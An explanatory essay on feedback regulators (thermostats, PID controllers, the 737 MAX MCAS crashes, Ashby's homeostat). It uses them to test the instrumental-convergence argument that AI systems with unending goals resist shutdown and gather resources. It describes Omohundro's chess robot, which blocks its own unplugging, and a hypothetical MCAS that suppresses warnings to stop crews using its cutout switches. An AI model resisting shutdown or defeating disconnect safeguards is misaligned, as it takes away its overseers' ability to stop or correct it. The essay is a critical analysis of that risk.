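# Thermostats, homeostats and other feedback regulators: keeping a condition true without seeking power

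## Maintenance goals and the argument that they lead to power-seeking

A feedback regulator measures a variable, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Examples include household thermostats, cruise control in cars, and the body's system of sweating in the heat and shivering in the cold. A regulator's job never ends, yet thermostats don't resist shutdown or gather resources. This is relevant to the theory of advanced AI because one argument in that field holds that a capable system with an unending job will do both in order to continue it.

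A wall thermostat set to 20 °C can run for decades, and anyone with a screwdriver can replace it. Suppose an AI's only instruction is also to keep the room at 20 °C, but it has an internet connection, a good understanding of heating, electricity supply and people, and the ability to plan years ahead. People disagree about whether anyone could replace this AI as easily.

### The parts of a feedback loop

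Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, uses the thermostat as his first example of an agent, by which he means a computer system that acts on its surroundings, without someone at the controls, to meet the objectives of its design. He apologises for the example as an overused one, but it does show every part that a regulator needs:

- The *sensor* measures the variable, here the temperature of the air.
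- The *set point* is the target value, here 20 °C.
- The *comparison* takes the reading and the set point and yields the error, the difference between them.
- The *actuator* is whatever acts on the world in response to the error. Here it is a switch with a heater behind it.
- A *disturbance* is anything outside the regulator that pushes the variable away from its set point, such as a frost or an open door.

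These parts form a loop because the sensor measures the actuator's effect. If someone opens a window and the air cools to 18 °C, the comparison yields an error of two degrees, the switch closes, and the heater warms the air. The sensor then measures the warmer air, which eventually causes the switch to open again. The loop does not identify the cause of the cooling, so a frost or a draught under the door would produce the same response. The loop can also fail. Wooldridge notes that with the door open, turning on the heating may have no effect on the temperature.

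### Goals that end and goals that do not

Kowalski (2011), in *Maintenance goals as the driving force of life*, groups the heating thermostat with a passenger on the London Underground, a fox, a wood louse and a Mars explorer. Each is in a changing world and goes through the same endless cycle of observing, thinking, deciding and acting, though the thinking may be only a fixed response to a stimulus.

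The goal behind a cycle like that is a *maintenance goal*, a goal of keeping a condition true, with no point at which it is finished. An *achievement goal* is a goal of bringing a condition about once. The two often work together. Kowalski's fox has a maintenance goal of eating whenever she is hungry. One day she is hungry and a crow has some cheese, so the maintenance goal gives rise to an achievement goal, which is to get some food and eat it. The achievement goal ends when she has eaten, but the maintenance goal remains.

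The difference is easy to put in symbols. Write T(t) for the temperature of the room at time t. "Warm the room to 20 °C" asks for

T(t) = 20 for some t,

whereas "keep the room at 20 °C" asks for

|T(t) − 20| ≤ δ for every t from now on,

where δ is a small tolerance. Textbook definitions have the same shape: in *Initial States and Goals*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, an achievement goal has to be true in the final state of a plan and a maintenance goal in every state along the way. A good deal hangs on the words "some" and "every". Once the room has reached 20 °C, nothing that happens tomorrow can undo the fact that it did. A maintenance goal gets no such security from past success, because one cold night in the thirtieth year is enough to break it.

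Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, give a more exact version for software agents. They write a maintenance goal as maintain(k, m, S, F), which means that once the context k holds, the agent keeps the condition m true until it believes that S or F has come about. F is a failure condition. They call S the "success condition", though they admit this is an unusual use of the term, since S marks the point when the goal stops being relevant. For the room, k might be that a tenant has moved in and S that the lease has run out. The claim that maintenance goals are never finished therefore needs qualifying, because a designer can give one an end. But maintaining the condition does not bring that end closer, since the lease runs out on the same date whether the room is kept at 20 °C or 12 °C.

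Harland and colleagues also distinguish reactive from proactive maintenance. In their example, a Mars rover needs enough battery charge to drive back to base. It can recharge when the level drops below some mark, which is reactive, or cut back its activity early so that the level does not drop so far, which is proactive. Proactive maintenance needs a *lookahead* mechanism to predict whether the condition will continue to hold. These predictions will generally be somewhat unreliable and reach only a limited way ahead. An ordinary thermostat has no such mechanism and turns on the heat after the room has become cold.

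### Instrumental convergence

The argument that capable systems will protect themselves is older than the present generation of AI, and its best-known early example is a chess-playing robot, which does not have a maintenance goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". He illustrated them with the chess robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so actions that allow it to be turned off score very low by its own measure, and it will act to prevent them. It will also try to copy itself to other machines and to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal.

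*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains the mechanism in terms of maximising expected utility. The robot gives every possible future a score, weights the scores by their probabilities and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the robot would win 1,000 more games if left alone, and there is an even chance that someone will unplug it tonight. If it carries on playing chess, its expected score is 500 wins. If it first secures the plug, and doing so means winning ten fewer games, its expected score is 990. The robot therefore secures the plug, although nobody put self-preservation into its goal. Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew can follow this reasoning and explain it to friends. The reasoning is simple, but it assumes that the robot can work out what would follow from each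 of its actions.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general idea *instrumental convergence*. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving cognition, improving technology and acquiring resources. The philosopher Gallow describes Bostrom as humble about what a superintelligence would want but confident about how it would pursue it.

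The argument also applies to achievement goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which restates it briefly, uses a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Fetching coffee is a simple achievement goal, and the robot has a reason to stay on only until it has delivered the cup (setting aside any doubt about whether it did). With a maintenance goal, that reason can last indefinitely. Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts from a goal that "extends some way into the future", and a goal of keeping something true forever extends as far as any goal can, so it can look like the worst case even though it sounds modest.

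The small size of the room does not obviously prevent power-seeking either. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about what happens within one small volume of space would have reason to collect resources from elsewhere, since it could use them to build ever stronger defences around that volume. He adds that this applies only if the resources are easy to get. An agent without the technology for that may well find that expansion is not worth the effort.

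### The argument in four steps

Put together, and applied to upkeep, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A maintenance goal is never finished.
2. So the system has reason to act now against whatever would break the condition later.
3. Shutdown, a shortage of resources and human interference are among the things that would break it.
4. A capable system will find and take the actions that prevent them.

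The conclusion is that the system resists shutdown and gathers resources, which makes it *power-seeking*. A power-seeking system acts to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from shutdown as a means to some other goal.

Step 1 is close to true by definition, apart from any stop conditions that a designer may add. Step 3 is mostly a fact about the world, and it holds for the thermostat as much as for the AI. If the electricity is cut in January, the room will not stay at 20 °C. Human interference is slightly less clear-cut. If the tenant turns the dial down to 17 °C, the thermostat has a new set point and regulates to that. But if the AI's goal is specifically that the room be at 20 °C, then, judged by that goal, a person who is about to change it to 17 °C is another thing that would make the room too cold.

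The argument goes wrong in steps 2 and 4 because "reason" has two senses. In the weaker sense, a system has reason to do something if doing it would help the condition to hold. A battery-powered thermostat has reason, in this sense, to replace its batteries before they run out. In the stronger sense, a system has reason to do something only if something inside it registers that the action would help and can move it to act accordingly. The claim that endless goals give reason for early action is true of every maintenance goal in the weaker sense, but step 4 depends on the stronger one.

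Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a similar gap in Bostrom's own statement of the thesis, which he splits into two claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, including power, would raise the chance of achieving many different goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. He argues that the second does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He then identifies a further claim, that agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, which needs its own argument. The conclusion of the four steps also leaves the degree open, since an AI gathers resources whether it orders a spare heater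 or takes over a power station.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies the same criticism to shutdown. Even if self-preservation would help with some goal, one cannot infer that an agent with that goal will avoid shutdown without specifying what else the agent values and how much. Respect for human preferences, for example, could lead it to accept shutdown. Predicting the worst outcomes requires a still stronger premise, because a catastrophe would also thwart many of the goals an agent might have.

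Defenders of the argument reply that designers cannot count on the restraining goals being there. Training often rewards a proxy for what people want, and a goal that produced good behaviour in training may produce different behaviour in a new setting. Thorstad grants that both things happen but doubts that they go far enough to support the argument, since current language models already understand why one should not give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research. (He finds the formal theorems on power-seeking no more conclusive than the informal arguments.) His objection has less force against the imaginary AI in the flat, which by stipulation has one instruction and nothing else to weigh against it. The objection is serious for a real system, but how serious depends on what training has actually instilled, and a system can understand why an action is wrong without having a settled disposition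 not to take it.

### What the thermostat refutes

If a thermostat has a goal in any real sense, that goal is a maintenance goal, and step 1 is true of it. But a thermostat does not seek power, and this one counterexample is enough to show that not every system with an unending goal does. An argument that moves straight from "its job is never done" to "it will not let us switch it off" therefore leaves something out.

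A thermostat has no tendency to seek power, not even one it is too weak to act on. *Agent Design Space*, a section in a later edition of the same textbook, describes a thermostat completely with two internal states (off and heating) and three states of the environment (cold, comfortable and hot). The thermostat heats when the environment is cold, turns off when it is hot, and stays in its current state when it is comfortable. These rules cover all six combinations of states, and none of them involves the mains supply, the tenant or next winter.

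The same textbook section helps distinguish how long a task lasts from the agent's *planning horizon*, which is how far into the future the agent looks when it decides what to do. The phrase "long-term goal" conflates the two. Non-planning agents do not consider the future, finite-horizon planners look a fixed number of steps ahead, and infinite-horizon planners plan on going on forever. A thermostat's task never ends, yet it has no planning horizon. A doctor who orders a test before choosing a treatment has a short task and a horizon of two steps. Step 1 is about the length of the task, so it doesn't imply any particular planning horizon.

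The thermostat does not refute the claim about capable planners, or contradict anything said by the argument's originators, Omohundro and Bostrom. Omohundro spoke of sufficiently powerful systems, and he tied their reasoning about their own future to "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". Bostrom requires a sufficient level of intelligence and thinks that an agent becomes more likely to recognise instrumental reasons as its intelligence grows. A thermostat does not look ahead, so it falls outside both claims.

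It is also a limited guide to where the danger comes from, because the thermostat differs from the imaginary AI in many ways at once. The thermostat makes no predictions, responds only to a wrong temperature, and has two possible outputs. It does nothing to ensure that the room will be warm next year. Any of these differences, or several together, might keep it harmless.

An old forum discussion suggests that planning alone does not lead to power-seeking. Under the post *Against Instrumental Convergence*, one participant asked how far the assumption of a perfect maximiser can be weakened before the convergence argument stops applying, and what minimal set of pieces the argument needs. A reply described a chess program that represents a win and searches for ways to reach it, but only among chess moves. The program has a goal and plans, but it will never defend its power supply, because no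 chess move does that. Another participant answered that it would still show convergence within chess, since it would keep returning to sub-plans that serve many other plans. That seems right, so the next question is what the program's plans can be about. Even the participant who offered the example did not think such a restriction would be very reliable outside a game.

For upkeep, something must be added to step 1 before the conclusion follows, and there are four obvious candidates. The first is lookahead, which means choosing an action by comparing predicted futures as well as by responding to the present error. The second is a wider *threat model* (the set of events that a system treats as dangers to its condition), which could grow from cold air to power cuts and then to the people who might cause them. The third is a larger *action space* (the set of things the system can do), which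 could grow from a switch to a bank account. The fourth is a change in the instruction, from keeping the room at 20 °C to making certain that it stays there. The AI in the flat already has the first three, and a designer could add any one of the four to a thermostat without the others.

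## How thermostats and PID controllers hold a condition, and how they fail

A regulator with none of these four additions can hold a condition for decades, but it can also kill people. A single heated room shows how both are possible.

Write T for the temperature of the room, T_out for the temperature outdoors (both in °C) and u for the output of the heater, which runs from 0 (off) to 1 (flat out). With time in hours, suppose that

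dT/dt = (T_out − T)/10 + 4u.

The first term is heat leaking through the walls. The room drifts towards the outdoor temperature at a tenth of the difference per hour. The second term is the heater, which at full output warms the room by 4 °C an hour. When it is 0 °C outdoors, a room at 20 °C loses 2 °C an hour, so the heater has to run at half output to keep it there. More generally, setting dT/dt to zero gives the temperature at which the room comes to rest for any steady output:

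T = T_out + 40u.

The set point is 20 °C throughout.

### On-off control

A basic household thermostat uses a switch that can only turn a heater fully on or off. Suppose it turns the heater on when the room cools to 19.5 °C and off when the room warms to 20.5 °C. Between those temperatures, in the *dead band*, it leaves the heater as it is. Without a dead band, the switch would flick on and off constantly as the reading wavered around 20 °C, and it would soon wear out.

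The room gains about 2 °C an hour with the heater on (4 from the heater, minus 2 lost through the walls) and loses about 2 °C an hour with it off. The temperature therefore takes about 30 minutes to cross the one-degree band in either direction. The heater is on half the time, so its average output is half its maximum, which is what the room needs.

If the weather warms to 10 °C, the room gains 3 °C an hour with the heater on and loses 1 °C an hour with it off, so the heater runs for 20 minutes and is off for 60. It is on a quarter of the time, which is again the right output for the weather: (20 − 10)/40 = 0.25. This fraction depends on how fast the room warms and cools, and on a mild day it warms faster and cools more slowly. The thermostat does not measure the outdoor temperature or calculate the fraction.

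### Proportional control and Watt's governor

If the heater has a dial instead of a switch, the controller can match the output to the size of the error. Write e for the error, 20 − T, and let

u = 0.25e,

with u stopping at 0 and 1. The number 0.25 is the *gain*. The heater runs flat out when the room is at 16 °C or below, eases off as the room warms, and is off at 20 °C.

This sounds like an improvement, but the room never gets to 20 °C. At 20 °C the error is zero, so the heater is off, and the room is still losing 2 °C an hour. It cools until the error is large enough to call up as much heat as the walls let out. Putting the control law into the equation for the room, with T_out = 0, gives the resting point:

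0 = −T/10 + 4 × 0.25 × (20 − T)

0 = 20 − 1.1T

T ≈ 18.2.

The heater then runs at about 0.45, which is what a room at 18.2 °C needs. The remaining 1.8 °C is the *offset*. For any gain K and any outdoor temperature, as long as the heater has not reached its limit, the same steps give

offset = (20 − T_out)/(1 + 40K).

The offset grows to 2.7 °C when it is −10 °C outside. Raising the gain tenfold, to 2.5, cuts the offset to 0.2 °C when it is 0 °C outside, but no finite gain removes it, because this controller produces heat only when there is an error.

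James Watt's governor for steam engines, from the late 1780s, works the same way without any electronics. The engine turns a spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When a heavier load slows the engine, the balls drop and the valve opens. James Clerk Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) defines a governor as the part of a machine that keeps its velocity "nearly uniform" when the driving power or the resistance varies. The speed is only nearly uniform because a heavier load needs more steam, and the valve lets in more steam only when the engine turns more slowly and the balls hang lower. Watt's engine therefore settles a little below its intended speed under load, as the room settles at 18.2 °C.

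### Integral and derivative terms

One way to remove the offset is to add a constant to the output. Bernhardsson and Åström recount in *Control System Design* that engineers noticed the offset early, called this constant "reset", and at first adjusted it by hand. In the room, u = 0.25e + 0.5 gives exactly 20 °C when it is 0 °C outdoors. If the outdoor temperature falls to −10 °C, the room settles at 19.1 °C until somebody raises the constant to 0.75.

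An *integral term* makes this adjustment automatically:

u = 0.25e + 0.1∫e dt.

The integral is a running total of the error. An hour spent 1 °C too cold adds 0.1 to the output, and an hour spent 1 °C too warm subtracts 0.1. While any error remains, the total and the output keep changing, so if the room settles at all, it settles at 20 °C. By then the total has reached 5 degree-hours, which supplies the 0.5 that someone would otherwise have to set by hand. On a day at −10 °C, the total settles at 7.5 degree-hours. So the total tracks the outdoor temperature, although the controller never measures it, and people disagree about whether that makes the total a small model of the world outside.

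A *derivative term* responds to how fast the error is changing. With all three terms the device is a PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative), the standard controller in industry:

u = 0.25e + 0.1∫e dt + 0.1 de/dt.

If someone opens a window and the room starts to cool at 3 °C an hour, the derivative term adds 0.3 to the output before the room is noticeably cold. When the room is warming quickly, the same term reduces the heater's output before the room reaches the set point.

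The first and last terms together make a kind of forecast. They equal 0.25 × (e + 0.4 de/dt), which is the gain times the error the room would have in 24 minutes if the error kept changing at its present rate. The controller only extends this trend in a straight line and, unlike predictive control, does not compare what would happen under different outputs.

The derivative term's forecast is sensitive to measurement noise. If the reading jitters by 0.1 °C within a minute, that is a rate of 6 °C an hour, and the derivative term swings the heater by 60% of its range. Bernhardsson and Åström therefore include a filter for measurement noise in their list of things a real PID controller needs.

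### A night at −30 °C

Suppose the outdoor temperature falls to −30 °C. Holding the room at 20 °C would now take an output of 50/40 = 1.25, but the heater's maximum is 1, so the room cools and settles at 10 °C. This is called *saturation*, when the regulator's output is at its limit and cannot correct any further.

Under on-off control, the switch has stayed closed since the room passed 19.5 °C. The proportional controller computes an output of 2.5, but the heater delivers only 1. With an integral term, the computed output keeps rising and reaches about 160 after a week of this weather, while the heater still delivers 1.

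With heating at full power, the room could reach 50 °C if insulation halved the leak through the walls or if a second heater of the same size were added. In the weaker of the two senses of "reason", the thermostat has a very good reason to order insulation, but it doesn't order any or look for a second heater.

The equation for the room contains the leak through the walls (the 10), the power of the heater (the 4) and the weather (T_out), but the equation for the controller contains none of these. The basic thermostat uses only the present error. An integral term adds the accumulated error, and a derivative term adds the error's rate of change. The controller's only output is u, and a bigger error only makes u bigger. The controller doesn't seek insulation because it has no way to detect that insulation would help and no output that could order it, not because it is holding back.

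The same holds for shutdown. If the tenant unplugs the heater, the room cools and the controller computes a larger u, as it would in a frost. If the tenant unplugs the controller, it computes nothing. The prospect of either being unplugged has no effect on the controller beforehand, because the temperature error is the same whether or not somebody is reaching for the plug.

A designer can make such a device much more persistent or more accurate, but this affects only its output, the number u. The integral controller is already about as persistent as a mechanism can be. It adds up the error over time, so if the setpoint is 20 °C and the room stays at 19.9 °C, it keeps raising u.

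### Delay, windup and bad sensors

Although these regulators cannot seek power, they can still go wrong in several well-known ways, none of which involves a plan or a wish to stay switched on.

*Delay* is the most common source of trouble. Suppose the reading lags 15 minutes behind the room, perhaps because the sensor sits inside a thick casing. The on-off thermostat then leaves the heater on for 15 minutes after the room rises above 20.5 °C, and off for 15 minutes after it falls below 19.5 °C. The room swings between about 19 °C and 21 °C, which most tenants would tolerate.

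Proportional control with the high gain of 2.5 does worse. By the time the reading reaches 20 °C, the room is already too warm, so the correction comes late and overshoots in the other direction. Each swing is bigger than the last until the heater's limits stop the growth. At this gain, the room's swings start to grow once the lag exceeds about nine minutes, compared with about an hour and 40 minutes at a gain of 0.25. A higher gain shrinks the offset but makes the loop more likely to oscillate, which is largely why engineers use an integral term instead. Steam engines with governors had the same problem, and Maxwell's paper is best known today for its analysis of when a governed machine settles down.

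The integral term causes its own problem, which engineers call *windup*. Suppose the cold night lasts 24 hours and the outdoor temperature then returns at once to 0 °C. The controller with the integral term has spent nearly the whole day at its limit with the room far too cold, and its running total has reached about 160 degree-hours, equivalent to an output of 16. After the weather warms, the room climbs back to 20 °C in a little under four hours. The on-off thermostat would turn the heater off at 20.5 °C, but the integral controller keeps it at full power for another 14 hours, because the total can shrink only while the room is too hot. The room reaches 35 °C and spends about 20 hours above the set point.

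Calerga's *PID Windup*, a guide to a teaching module, explains that the feedback loop is broken when the process saturates. A change in the computed output no longer changes the heat, so the error persists and the integral keeps growing. In the example in MathWorks' *Anti-Windup Control Using a PID Controller*, the target is well within the actuator's range, but after a step in the set point the controller's output still takes a considerable time to return within the actuator's limits. The example fixes this with back-calculation, an extra feedback loop that discharges the integral whenever the output hits a limit. A cruder remedy is to stop adding to the integral while the heater is at full power. In the cold-day example, that alone lowers the peak from 35 °C to about 20.4 °C.

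Windup is also the closest a PID controller comes to reacting to an interruption. If the tenant unplugs the heater for a day and leaves the controller running, the total grows for as long as the room is cold, and the room overheats when the tenant plugs the heater back in. The total would have grown in the same way if the heater had burnt out, although someone unfamiliar with windup might think the controller was making up for lost time.

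A regulator holds its sensor's reading at the set point, so the room is at the set point only if the reading is right. If the sensor reads 5 °C too low, an integral controller set to 20 °C will hold the room at 25 °C while the display shows 20 °C. If the sensor of an on-off thermostat sticks at 15 °C, the heater stays on and the room climbs to 40 °C. If it sticks at 22 °C, the heater stays off and the room falls to the outdoor temperature.

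Crossed wires are worse still, because they can reverse the sign of the error. The proportional controller then adds heat when the room is too warm and removes it when the room is too cold. A room that starts at 22 °C cools to 0 °C, while one that starts at 23 °C heats up to 40 °C.

Finally, regulators that each work properly can work against each other, because each responds to the other's output as a disturbance. For example, a room might have a heater set to 20 °C and an equally powerful air conditioner set to 19 °C, both with integral control. Between those temperatures, the room is below the heater's setpoint and above the air conditioner's, so both outputs climb. The heater reaches its limit first because it was already at half output. The room ends up at 19 °C, with the heater at full output and the air conditioner at slightly more than half, although keeping the room at that temperature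 needs less than half of that heat and no cooling.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Both crashes involved a faulty sensor, a badly specified response and two controllers working against each other.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls. MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It moved the stabiliser back when the measured angle had dropped far enough.

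MCAS was designed to make the controls feel right near a stall, and in particular similar enough to the previous model that pilots would need no simulator training, rather than to hold the angle of attack at a set point. But it had the parts of a thermostat (a sensor, a threshold and an actuator) and depended just as heavily on its sensor reading. On any given flight, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

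KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on Lion Air flight 610, describes what happened when that one reading was wrong. On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a nearly new aircraft. The replacement read about 21° too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew countered it each time. After 12 activations, and 3 minutes and 40 seconds spent working out what was wrong, they used the two cutout switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. Further activations had no effect, and the crew flew on to Jakarta and landed.

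The following morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. The captain did not have that diagnosis. His crew's manuals did not mention MCAS, the previous crew had not reported using the switches, and the same faulty reading was also setting off several other warnings. In a little over five minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and the captain brought it back up with the electric trim switches on his control wheel. Those switches interrupted MCAS but also reset it, so it started again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot let go.

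Like the heater and the air conditioner, the pilot and the MCAS software were working against each other, in this case on one stabiliser. The captain mostly managed to counter the software. Then he handed over to the first officer, apparently without mentioning how much trimming he was doing, and the first officer's corrections were too short to undo MCAS's changes. In less than a minute the stabiliser went from 5.4 units on the trim scale to 0.3, almost fully nose-down. The pull needed on the control column reached 103 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board.

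KNKT concluded that MCAS was "not a fail-safe design", since a single sensor failure could set it off. Its account of how that came about is mostly about limits and assumptions:

- Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6° of stabiliser movement. After flight tests it raised the limit to 2.5° for low speeds, out of a physical maximum of 4.2° in the nose-down direction. Two uncorrected activations were then enough to reach the stop.
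- On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that protection whenever MCAS was active.
- Boeing's engineers and test pilots did discuss repeated false activations. They judged them no worse than a single one, on the assumption that pilots would trim each of them out fully.
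- In the safety analysis Boeing put a false activation in the class "Major", which is two classes below "Catastrophic" and did not require a second sensor.

Bad readings of this kind are rare, but Boeing had reason to expect them. KNKT cites 25 false or apparently unexplained stall warnings during or soon after take-off in the 737 fleet over 17 years. Failures of the angle-of-attack sensor caused most of them.

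It happened again less than five months later, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators, describes how the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5° shortly after take-off, while the right one showed about 15°. The autopilot was the first regulator to go wrong. The false angle led another computer to calculate a minimum speed that was far too high, and the autopilot lowered the nose to gain speed, until it disconnected after 32 seconds.

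MCAS then activated for nine seconds, and again soon afterwards. This crew knew about the cutout switches and most likely used them within 40 seconds of the first activation. When MCAS triggered a third time, the flight recorder registered the command, but the stabiliser did not move.

That did not save the aircraft, because the stabiliser was still where MCAS and the crew's partial corrections had left it. The pilots were pulling on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported it wasn't working. About two and a half minutes after cutting the power, the crew restored it and made two brief trim inputs. About five seconds later, MCAS activated for the fourth time. The nose dropped by about eight degrees in three and a half seconds, and the recordings ended 23 seconds after that activation began.

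How much MCAS was to blame is disputed. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, the Ethiopian investigators named a single probable cause, repeated nose-down inputs that MCAS made because of a false reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board replied that the crew's handling of the emergency was also a cause. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traced both crashes to faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness at Boeing and weak oversight by the regulator. These explanations are compatible, and in all of them the software responded to a false reading as its designers had specified.

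### Harm that a switch can stop

When the pilots countered MCAS, it paused, then resumed five seconds later. To them it must have seemed to be resisting, and KNKT itself writes that the software "continues to work against them". But MCAS could not detect or change the position of the cutout switches. Its control law had six inputs: whether the aircraft was on the ground, the flap position, the angle of attack, the pitch rate, the airspeed and the Mach number. Its output was a command to the stabiliser. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS issued its third command to a motor that had no power, and it did not respond to the loss of power.

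Two things therefore limited the harm MCAS could do. It could act only through the stabiliser, and moving the switches stopped it. Neither limit guarantees a good outcome. A stabiliser at full travel can destroy an airliner, and cutting the power leaves the aircraft in whatever state it has already reached. People also have to find the switches in time, which is difficult if nobody has told them that the system exists. Even so, the switches were dependable. They stopped MCAS on both flights on which a crew used them, and their use on the first flight did not enable the software to block them on the second.

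A system that worked against disconnection would take away that safeguard. A hypothetical version of MCAS might also monitor the cutout switches, predict that the crew was about to use them, and prevent it, for example by suppressing the warning that would have led the crew to the right checklist. Its designers could no longer count the switches as an independent safeguard, because the faulty system could interfere with their use. A false reading would also be more dangerous, since the software could stop the crew from correcting the resulting error. A better sensor would have prevented both of the real crashes. It would also make the hypothetical MCAS less likely to go wrong, but the crew still could not count on being able to disconnect it.

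## Ashby's homeostat: adapting by blind trial

None of the regulators described so far can change its own response, so crossed wires ruin them all. If someone connects an autopilot to the ailerons (the hinged flaps that roll an aircraft) the wrong way round, it will deepen every roll it should correct, until the aircraft crashes. Ashby (1952) used this example in *Design for a Brain* to explain the homeostat, a machine he had completed in 1948. A homeostat with crossed wires would also deepen the roll at first, but once the roll became large enough, the machine would start changing its own connections and would stop only when it reached an arrangement that levelled the aircraft.

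W. Ross Ashby was a psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a hospital in Gloucester. According to Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, he built the homeostat from military surplus parts, and its only purpose was to regain stability after a disturbance. Newspapers claimed more for it, and Pickering (2010), in *The Cybernetic Brain*, cites a front-page *Daily Herald* article headlined "The Clicking Brain Is Cleverer Than Man's".

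### Four magnets and 390,625 settings

The homeostat has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and it keeps all four magnets near their central positions. Each magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at either end, so the voltage on the wire depends on where the magnet points. The unit turns this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation from the centre. It sends the current to the other three units and can also feed it back to itself. In each receiving unit, the current flows through a coil, which pushes that unit's magnet one way or the other.

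One control sets the direction of each incoming current and another sets its strength. Write x₁ to x₄ for the deviations of the four magnets, and a₁₂ for the strength and direction of the connection into unit 1 from unit 2. The water slows the magnets, so to a fair approximation

dx₁/dt = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄,

and likewise for the other three. With some sets of these sixteen numbers, a magnet that somebody pushes aside comes back to the centre. With others, the units amplify each other's movements and the magnets run away. If the numbers never changed, this would be an ordinary regulator, and whether it worked would depend on the wiring.

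Ashby therefore gave each unit a stepping switch, which puts a different value on a connection at each of its 25 positions. The four switches together give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. A relay closes when a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, and while the relay stays closed, the switch moves to its next position every two or three seconds. When the magnet comes back, the relay opens and the switch stays where it is.

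Ashby took the values on the switches from a published table of random numbers, which was the machine's only source of randomness. After that, the four deviations and the four switch positions determined what it would do next. The trials were blind because the order of the values was unrelated to whatever had gone wrong.

### Reversing a connection

In the simplest of Ashby's demonstrations, one unit feeds back into itself, so that dx/dt = ax. If a is negative, the push opposes the deviation and the magnet returns to the centre. If a is positive, the magnet runs away. Ashby began with a stable setting, pushed the magnet aside and watched it come back. Then he reversed the connection, so that a became positive. The magnet swung past the 45° mark and the switch stepped to a new value, which happened to have the right sign. The magnet returned, and did so again when he pushed it again. When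 he reversed the connection a second time, the switch passed through three values that failed and stopped at the fourth.

With two units, the machine can compensate for a fault in a connection that its switch does not control. Ashby kept the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 under his own control and left the connection from 2 back to 1 to the switch. Call their strengths b and a, and suppose that each magnet also has a pull of strength c towards its own centre:

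dx₁/dt = −cx₁ + ax₂

dx₂/dt = bx₁ − cx₂.

Both magnets settle if ab is less than c², which is always true when a and b have opposite signs. Reversing b can therefore make a stable pair unstable, and a switch that cannot change b can restore stability by reversing a. After Ashby's first reversal, one step of the switch restored stability, and his records show that the action of unit 2 on unit 1 had also reversed. After his second reversal, the switch needed three steps.

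He also tried complications he hadn't thought of until the machine was finished. With three units running, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The system became unstable, the switches stepped, and the magnets settled under a new arrangement. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new arrangement worked only with the fibre in place.

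### Essential variables and ultrastability

Ashby meant the homeostat as a model of how animals learn, and he needed a definition of success that did not mention wants or purposes. He based it on a species' *essential variables*, which are closely tied to survival and to each other, so that a large change in one soon brings large changes in the rest. A man whose systolic blood pressure drops from 120 to 30 will soon die, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one hardly matters. On this definition, an animal survives as long as every essential variable stays within its limits. This condition has the same form as the goal of keeping a room within δ of 20 °C at every time from now on.

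An *ultrastable* system has two feedback loops. The inner loop is ordinary feedback, which holds the variables steady using the existing connections. The outer loop acts only when a variable goes out of bounds, and then keeps changing the connections until it reaches a set with which the inner loop works. Haug reports that Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), called this "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day".

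The outer loop has to start searching before an essential variable reaches its limit, or the animal will die. Ashby thought pain helps start the search in time. He cites a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Several times her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

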